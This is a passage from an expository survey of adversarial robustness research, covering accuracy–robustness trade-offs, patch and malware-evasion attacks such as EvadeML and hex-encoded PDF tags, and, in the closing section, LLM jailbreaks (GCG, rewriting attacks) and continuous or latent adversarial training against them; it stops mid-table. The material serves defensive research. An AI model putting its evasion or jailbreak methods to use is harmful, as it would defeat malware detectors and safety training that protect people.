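In a simpler example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are points on a line and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. An attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into the next stripe. A perfect classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that gives the same answer everywhere gets 50%.

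Both examples rely on a set that is arguably too large. In the striped example, the attacker moves the point to where its true label is different. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, an altered input looks the same as an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Anyone who didn't know it had been altered would be right to give it the other label. The conflict arises because the objective still requires the original label.

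Zhang and colleagues treated the conflict as something a designer could adjust. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term rewards the correct answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change of answer within the ball, and 1/λ sets its weight. They varied the weight with a fairly small network:

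| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust (ε = 0.031) | Digits clean | Digits robust (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On the photographs, the first increase in the weight raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while the second raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On the digits, training for robustness lowers clean accuracy very little, so the loss depends on the task as well as on the method.

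### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied by measuring the distance between real classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. Two balls can overlap only if their centres are less than two radii apart, so no ball around an image of one class overlaps a ball around an image of another. Yang and colleagues found the same in three other datasets after setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

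They then proved that a perfect classifier exists for data like this, one that gives every input the label of the class with the nearest member. If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r leaves an image closest to its own class. The theorem does not cover the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because random noise makes the classes there overlap. The conflict in that example also appears only when the attacker can move each feature by at least the distance between the class averages.

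So the conflict isn't inherent in these collections of images, but a network may still be unable to learn the perfect classifier from them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and a simple algorithm always learns one with 100% clean accuracy. It proves that every learning algorithm nevertheless averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

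The experiments of Yang and colleagues also suggest that learning is the difficulty. Their adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. The network was therefore large enough, and the optimisation good enough, to fit the balls around most of its training images, but much of this robustness didn't carry over to new images.

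They tried to improve this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. Moving along a fixed trade-off between the two could not have raised both. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and with plain adversarial training the robust accuracy fell slightly.

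### When the correct label changes inside the ball

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the collections. The ball around an image can be far from every image of another class in the collection and still contain a picture that people would put in a different class. A network that learns to ignore every change within that ball will misclassify the picture. Researchers call this insensitivity excessive invariance.

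Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found the fault in ordinary networks too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), they could change what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal response. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) connects the fault with Lp robustness. One of its examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most digit pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so the classifier ignores nearly all small changes and scores very well on the L∞ ball. But it also deletes any pen stroke drawn in a grey just below the threshold, so a 1 and a 4 that people can easily tell apart may become the same image.

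Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often this happens with digits. For each test digit, their program looked through the training digits of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the test digit. It then altered the test digit to resemble that one as far as the norm allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label:

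| Permitted change | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the radius of 0.3 for digits. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so their theorem allows a perfect classifier for those digits at this radius. In about a fifth of the balls, though, the program found an image that people labeled differently. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such images hardly ever occur in the collection.

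Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether networks matched the new human labels on the digits that had changed class. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network matched 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that radius matched none. They also tested a network proven to give the original label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered at that radius, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is correct, but the original label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images.

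A smaller radius doesn't entirely solve this. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. An Lp ball small enough to exclude every change of label also excludes some harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

None of this showed in clean accuracy, which was 99% for every network. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the digit collection is unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the collection, and small changes to an image hardly affect it, but it is a poor guide to whether a new drawing is an 8. Training on oversized balls can therefore do harm that the usual test images don't reveal, and we can't assume that excessive invariance explains the ten points lost on CIFAR-10.

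### Photographs that people misread too

Sharif and colleagues had fooled people with changes well above the standard radius of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some balls are too large even at the standard radius. They used AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that has become the usual test, to attack their best network. The network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered images, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

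Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The people did about 25% worse on them than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear object of the wrong class. Most of the others no longer showed any clear object.

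In control terms, AutoAttack on this ball is a conservative test, because it can fail a network on images whose correct label has changed. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But people could still read the other 1,902 images the network got wrong, so the oversized ball accounts for a little over a quarter of its failures.

That share is a rough estimate, because the panel was only three researchers and they saw only images that had fooled the network. The attack was also tuned to this network, and earlier work by other researchers had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. So a less robust network probably fails on many more images that people can read.

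Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images, in which case the network learns from some wrong labels. They did not measure how much clean accuracy the network loses by training on the oversized ball.

### Data, network size and the current figures

If the ball were the main cause of the lost clean accuracy, more data should not help much while the ball stays the same. The leaderboard of RobustBench allows a rough check. These four CIFAR-10 networks have the same design, and the adversarially trained ones all faced AutoAttack with a radius of 8/255. The synthetic images come from programs that generate new pictures resembling the collection:

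| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 1 million synthetic images (2021) | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| Adversarial, 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Adversarial, 20 million synthetic images from a better generator (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Training on a hundred times as many images from 2021 generators hardly changed clean accuracy. Fewer but better images recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, with the same ball and the same size of network. The training recipes differed in other ways, and an ordinary network might also improve with the better images. Even so, the ball alone probably didn't cause the loss.

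Network size affected robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With the same 100 million images, the largest network in the 2021 study reached 66.10% robust accuracy and 88.74% clean accuracy, while the smallest reached 58.50% and 87.35%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) had tried a cheaper source of data, in which an ordinary network labels extra photographs and the robust network trains on those labels.

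As of April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still had the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. An entry called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Another entry combines a robust network with a second network and reaches 69.71% robust accuracy and 95.19% clean accuracy, the latter slightly above that of the ordinary network in the table. Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy, at the same radius. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Croce and colleagues use a radius of only 4/255, and the best AutoAttack results in mid-2024 were just under 60%.

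The size of the ball also seems to matter. The researchers who introduced the better generator also trained a larger network for the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Croce and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 95.54%, compared with 93.25% for the same design trained on the L∞ ball. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing every number by the L∞ limit of 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. The L2 ball therefore excludes most of what the L∞ ball allows. However, neither ball contains the other, so shape may also contribute to the difference in accuracy.

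Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far data and network size could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss. For images of perfect quality it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. The fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the 90.46% estimated for people. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network took something over 10²¹.

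The two limits agree closely, which fits the explanation that invalid images cause the remaining errors. But the prediction extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond any experiment, and the human estimate depends on three people. The more practical finding is that present methods run out of computing power long before the ball itself becomes the limit.

### Margins wider than the ball requires

Training can also push a network's decision boundary further from the training images than robustness within the ball requires. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. Balls of radius 0.031 around them leave a gap of 0.15, and the boundary between the classes could lie anywhere in that gap. If training pushes the boundary too far from one image, new images of the other class may end up on the wrong side. The network then loses clean accuracy without gaining robustness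 within the balls.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli developed a method to reduce this excess margin by adding "helper" examples during training. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that adversarially trained networks have larger margins than robustness requires, and that more images have an excessive margin as the radius grows, especially images near the boundary. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) traces the loss of accuracy to a wrong estimate of each image's margin. If the estimate is too high, accuracy on new images falls while accuracy on the training images may stay the same, which is the pattern Yang and colleagues observed.

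The leaderboard results partly support this. With one million synthetic images and a small 18-layer network, the helper method reached 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, compared with 83.53% and 56.66% for another method using the same network design and number of images. With the larger network design from the table above, it gained only 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Excess margin may therefore be a bigger problem for small networks, though two pairs of results are too few to be sure.

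Robust accuracy on new images starts to fall if adversarial training continues for too long. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) reports that the usual remedies, such as stopping early, reduce clean accuracy further, but that helper examples recover some of it without reducing robust accuracy. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from how researchers train on the ball, and they can recover that part without changing the ball.

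These causes also affect one another. A network that must give the same answer under every pattern of pixel changes has more to learn than one that faces only changes in light and camera angle, so it probably needs more data and parameters. An oversized set could therefore contribute to the shortage of data, and the gains from better synthetic images don't rule this out. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the data and network the same and replace the ball with a set of changes that can really occur.

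## 2018–2026: attacks outside the ball and training on structured sets

Control engineers who described errors more exactly could keep controllers that a norm-ball test would have rejected. Several research groups have tried the equivalent for classifiers by training them on stickers, rotations, synonyms or working malware, either alongside arbitrary small changes or instead of them. This often works much better against the kinds of changes used in training. But an attacker, unlike a physical process such as a distillation column, can respond by switching to a different kind of change.

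### Attacks that were missing from training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks trained on Lp balls against six other attacks. One limits the total size of the pixel changes (the L1 norm), and another bends the image slightly. A third alters the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use, and the other three cover it with fog, snow or striped noise. The attacker tunes each effect against the network, for example by changing the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

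To score a network on an attack, they added up its accuracy at six sizes of change and divided by the total for the best networks trained on that same attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack itself. These are some of their results on a hundred categories of ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, L∞ attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
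|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, radius 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, radius 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on an L∞ ball of small radius gives some protection against the unseen attacks. Enlarging the ball beyond about 8/255 reduces both that protection and clean accuracy. Choosing the radius by L∞ score alone would lead to 16/255, which gives a worse network than 4/255 in both other columns. L2 training did better on the unseen attacks, though it hardly helped against fog. Training on both balls raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

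Each of the six attacks is quite easy to resist if the designer knows about it, since at least one network in the study scored above 80 against each. The scores in the table may also overstate robustness, because the attacker had to make the network give one randomly chosen wrong answer, which is harder than causing any error.

AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of simple alterations, provides some protection without adversarial training. It raised one network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved the network's clean accuracy.

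### Adding sets together

One remedy is to add the missing changes to the set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, combined an L∞ ball of radius 4/255 with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. A network trained on the ball alone classified 71.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under L∞ attacks, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between the ball and the rotations. When they instead ran both attacks on every training image and trained on whichever did more damage, accuracy against the combined set rose to 65.7%.

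A union of attacks can also be too broad for any classifier to resist. Tramèr and Boneh show this with the constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues, where a classifier must use the one strong feature instead of the many weak ones to resist an L∞ attacker. An L1 attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same total spread over 10,000 weak features would move their average by only 0.0002, so a classifier must use the weak features to resist this attacker. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer.

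The tradeoff is less extreme on real images, but a network still loses accuracy when it must resist both kinds of attack. On handwritten digits, separate networks reached 91.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. The best single network reached 83.8% when the attacker could choose either kind.

The attacker can also mix the two, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. This reduced the digit network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%, and the CIFAR-10 network's from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing perturbations from two norm balls does much less harm. For a linear classifier, using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other changes the score by at most a weighted average of the two worst changes, which cannot exceed the larger of them. Rotations move pixels instead of adding to their values, so this argument doesn't cover them.

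How well the training algorithm searches the union matters too. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced three separate attacks with one. At each step, their attack tries an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step, returns each result to its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively:

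| Training | Clean | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 ball only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined attack | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

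"Worst of three separate attacks" and "Combined attack" have the same objective and set, so the 12-point difference in the last column comes from a better search. Compared with training on the L∞ ball alone, training with the combined attack triples accuracy against the union and lowers clean accuracy by about two points.

A union of balls includes changes that a single ball misses, but it still contains every impossible change from each ball. A designer has to exclude those impossible changes to reduce conservatism the way μ does.

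### Stickers and patches

An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by putting a sticker on a road sign or wearing patterned glasses. These changes cover a small area but alter its pixels by large amounts, so they lie far outside the usual L∞ ball. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) therefore defined a set of attacks in which the attacker places one fixed-size rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern.

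Running PGD at every position would be slow, so the search first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it increases the loss most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle there. A faster version tries only the positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.

They tested the resulting networks on an existing attack that puts several small stickers on stop signs. An undefended network recognised 25% of the altered signs, the best network trained on L∞ balls recognised 42.5%, and a network trained on rectangles recognised 90.5%. The rectangle doesn't match the stickers exactly, but it was evidently close enough for the training to help. The test used only 40 signs and added the stickers digitally.

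They also trained networks to recognise ten people's faces, using rectangles that covered about 10% of the image. A separate attack then placed a patch at a random position to make the network name a chosen person:

| Training | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| L∞ balls, up to 16/255 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
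| Rectangle, 100 × 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Rectangle, 70 × 70 pixels | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

The network trained on L∞ balls did worse against small patches than the undefended one, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. Wu and colleagues checked whether the training had failed and found that the network resisted L∞ attacks fairly well, so the problem was that the L∞ ball was the wrong set for patch attacks.

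Training on rectangles did not reduce clean accuracy on the faces, but on road signs it reduced clean accuracy from 98.7% to 92.5%, compared with 97.0% for L∞ training. With the faster search, clean accuracy was 95.8%, and accuracy on the altered stop signs was 84%. So training on a set that fits the attack better doesn't always preserve more clean accuracy, probably because a rectangle can hide much of a small sign.

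### Sets based on perception or examples

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to describe every change that people would not notice. They pass two images through a neural network, record how strongly its internal units respond to each, and rescale the responses to form a vector φ. The distance between images x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

and the uncertainty set contains every image within a distance ε of the original. In an online study, this distance agreed well with people's judgements of how visible seven types of change were.

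The set has a complicated shape, so an attack can't return a point to it by limiting each pixel. One of their attacks maximises

loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

instead. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with the distance outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a harmful image inside.

They trained a network with a faster version of this attack and tested it on five others: L∞, L2, rearranged pixels, altered colours and JPEG changes. On a hundred categories of ImageNet, it classified 32.5% of images correctly when the attacker could use any of the five, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. The perceptual training used none of the five, so this set extends further than the balls do. But the network still misclassified about two-thirds of the images, and the strongest perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the study's most robust network to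 2.4%. The set also leaves out visible changes that don't alter what an image shows, such as stickers.

The distance depends on a network already trained to tell images apart. This fits the earlier proof by Tramèr and colleagues that a perfect distance measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If the network does not detect a difference that matters to people, the set will include images whose correct label has changed.

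A designer can also learn the set from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns from pairs of original and altered images. The network takes an original image and a short vector z, and produces an altered image. The uncertainty set is everything the network can produce while z stays within a norm ball. The ball limits z instead of the pixels, so pixels change together as they did in the examples.

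One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with common kinds of corruption as its examples. Under the hardest of three tests on the learned set, existing networks trained against L2 and L∞ perturbations had robust accuracies of 20.6% and 23.6%, respectively. The generator may leave out real corruptions or produce images that no real corruption would, and either flaw would make the test less realistic.

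### Malware that must still work

Designers know more about which changes are feasible when an altered input must still perform a function. A malicious PDF, for example, must still run its harmful code when someone opens it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used this requirement to compare a real attack with a mathematical one in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*.

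The real attack, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file. It runs each version on an isolated computer to check that the file is still harmful, keeps the versions that look most innocent to the detector, and edits those again. The mathematical attack never touches a file. It starts from the list of features x₀ that the detector extracts, and looks for a list x that minimises

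f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion score. Only the size of the change matters to this attack, so it may delete the feature that records the harmful script itself.

Tong and colleagues ran each attack on a detector, added the disguised examples to the training data as malicious, retrained the detector, and repeated the process. They also tried a version of the mathematical attack that could not alter "conserved" features, those that an attacker can't change alone without breaking the malware. An algorithm found eight of these among the 6,087 features of a detector called SL2013, and seven among the 961 features of its successor, Hidost. Both detectors look at a file's structure. PDFRate looks at its contents, and the version below uses numerical features, for which Tong and colleagues did not define conserved ones. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that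 EvadeML failed to disguise:

| Detector | No defence | Trained on any feature change | Trained with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |

For SL2013 and Hidost, only the set differs, so this is close to the comparison that is missing for photographs. Removing the impossible changes from the set improved robustness by 25 to 30 points. It also improved detection of ordinary malware, especially when false alarms had to be very rare.

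The detector became worse at resisting changes a real attacker could make, probably because it was trained against impossible ones. If the mathematical attack deletes the harmful script and the training data still label the result malicious, the detector learns not to rely on the script, which is one of the few things a real attacker has to keep.

The designer can't use the conserved features alone, because many harmless PDF files also contain scripts. A detector based on SL2013's eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware while raising false alarms on 4% of harmless files.

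PDFRate is an exception. Training on arbitrary feature changes protected it completely against EvadeML, slightly better than training on EvadeML did. However, it then missed more ordinary malware when false alarms had to be rare. A version with binary features resisted every EvadeML attack without special training, so the choice of features can matter more than which set of changes is used in training.

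### When unrealistic training is enough

Generating realistic attacks can be very slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, report that one altered Windows program took 45 seconds to produce, whereas PGD needed 0.002 seconds to alter a list of features. They therefore asked whether cheap, unrealistic examples would do for training. The table gives accuracy against a realistic attack in each field:

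| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers whose operator wants its traffic to look normal. The features of that traffic depend on one another. For example, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples obeyed all such rules, but training on those examples gave complete protection on this dataset and two others.

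The rule for replacing a true set with a larger one helps to explain why. The realistic botnet attack and PGD had the same limit, an L2 distance of 12, so the ball contained every change that the realistic attack could make. Both attacks also relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. On all three datasets, training on the larger set with PGD reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than training on the realistic attack did. Dyrmishi and colleagues had made PGD stop as soon as it fooled the network, which probably made its training examples milder.

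In the text tasks, neither attack's set of perturbations contained the other's. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", while the unrealistic one introduced misspellings such as "pKorly". Training on misspellings gave partial protection against the synonym attack, and training for four times as long did not close the gap.

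For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program and checks that it still works. It moved programs vastly further in feature space than the unrealistic attacks did, and in different directions. One unrealistic attack, MoEvA2, satisfied every feature constraint that Dyrmishi and colleagues had listed, but training on its examples still left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the undefended detector. MoEvA2 had changed only a few features related to byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed the functions that a program imports. A correct list of constraints is therefore of little use if the search explores only a small part of what they allow.

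This is weaker evidence against training on unrealistic examples than it looks. The PGD examples came from a neural network, but the detector under test was a random forest. The researchers also retrained the detector on one batch of examples, while Tong and colleagues repeated the attack after each round of training. Training against repeated unrealistic attacks might have worked better.

In fraud detection, which changes are feasible depends on people as well as on file formats. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a measure for credit fraud that, unlike an Lp norm, accounts for how important each feature is and whether human staff check it.

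### When the attacker leaves the set

The main objection to a narrower set is that it protects only against an attacker who stays within it. For example, the face-recognition network trained on 100 × 50 rectangles was 97.2% accurate when patches covered 15% of the image, but 24.2% accurate when they covered 25%, only five points better than L∞ training. Kang and colleagues cite online advertisers as attackers who do adapt, altering the pixels of their adverts to defeat blockers trained on the previous generation.

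A set learned from past attacks can be too narrow even if those attacks were powerful. Tong and colleagues tested the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML against other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, can only add features to a malicious file, which is less than EvadeML can do, yet in most cases it fooled the detectors every time. Detectors trained on the mathematical attack with conserved features fixed resisted MalGAN every time. But training on one realistic attack can also protect against another. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on one synonym attack protected text classifiers about as well against a second.

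The structure can also be wrong. An expert might assume the conserved features of a malicious PDF are the ones related to scripts. When Tong and colleagues fixed only those features, SL2013 resisted EvadeML completely, but Hidost resisted it only 53% of the time, compared with 70% when no features were fixed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest learning constraints from realistic examples, such as earlier attack attempts, but their own malware data show that such examples can omit changes an attacker could make. AIMED never changes which shared libraries a program imports, because it doesn't include that operation. Constraints learned from its examples would treat those features as fixed and leave the detector unprepared for an attacker who altered them.

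An overly large set can give useful protection by accident. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that spells certain tags in a PDF file in hexadecimal code, so that PDFRate's software doesn't recognise them. This changes features that were supposed to be conserved. The numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML then caught only 30% of the malicious files, while the one trained on any feature change caught all of them. Fixing the conserved features during training does not always leave a detector this vulnerable. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate, trained with those features fixed, still caught 98% because it had learned to use the other features as well.

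Designers can more safely exclude a change from the uncertainty set if it would defeat the attacker's purpose than if attackers just haven't made it yet. For example, they can exclude changes that would stop malware from running or make a disguised insult inoffensive to its readers. Tong and colleagues held about eight features fixed for this reason and let thousands vary, so their set was still very wide. It is much harder to say what an attacker can't do to a photograph.

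## 2024–2026: norm balls inside language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but clever wording, known as a jailbreak, can get past the refusal. An obvious remedy is adversarial training, which finds the worst wording of each request and trains the model to refuse it. If an attacker can only type, the true uncertainty set is the set of possible texts, which is easier to state than the set for photographs. But searching text is slow, so from 2024 several groups instead trained models against perturbations within norm balls around their internal vectors. Hardly any point in those balls corresponds to text, which raises control engineers' old worries that an uncertainty set may leave out real errors and include impossible ones.

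### From text to embeddings

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and an attacker may add 20 to the end of a request, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings. PGD can't search them directly because it moves in small steps, and there are no intermediate values between tokens. The usual substitute, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, then tries them on the model. R2D2, an early training method, uses endings found this way. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example.

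They therefore replaced the set. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Their attack adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, so every token has its own L2 ball. Let x be a dangerous request and h a harmful answer to it. The inner step uses gradients to look for the changes that maximise

log p(h | x + δ),

where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The outer step adjusts the model to minimise the average of

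log p(h | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) − log p(a | q),

where r is a refusal and a is a good answer to an ordinary question q. The first two terms make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely under attack. Without the third, the model could learn to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues call the method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model, are enough for its inner search. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds on a single processor, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. A variant that doesn't need the ordinary questions used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over all of training.

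### Balls deeper in the network

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the ball further in, to the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. If f is the network up to the chosen layer and g is the rest, the problem is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

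This attacker only tries to make the correct answer y less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the attacker aim for a specific harmful answer and let it change four layers at once, each within its own L2 ball. They combined this with the embedding attack, which together took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The saving in processor time over R2D2 was smaller, about 36-fold, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel.

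In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the eight gradient steps of the inner search still take about two thirds of the computation in latent training. They cut the computation per training step by about 30%, with some loss of robustness, by running the search on a pruned copy of the model and updating far fewer parameters.

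### What the balls leave out

An attacker who can only type can't make small changes to an embedding. Casper and colleagues note that they aren't defending against someone who can edit activations, and that some activations in their set can't arise from any real input. They see this as an advantage, since a fault that is hard to trigger with text may be easy to trigger by changing activations directly. They exclude some of these unreachable activations by keeping each changed activation within the range that occurs in the current batch.

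The balls also fail the covering condition. Xhonneux and colleagues used radii of 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 lengths apart, at least 14 times the radius, so swapping a word for an unrelated one moves its embedding outside the ball. Adding text to the end of a request also produces a point outside the ball, because every point inside has the same number of tokens as the original request. Resisting every change in the ball therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist any of the usual text attacks, and only experiments can show whether the training helps.

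It often helps a great deal. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six open models. The table gives results for four of them. In the "rewriting" attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request, and the last column is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model:

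| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | Rewriting attack success, before and after | Preferred answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
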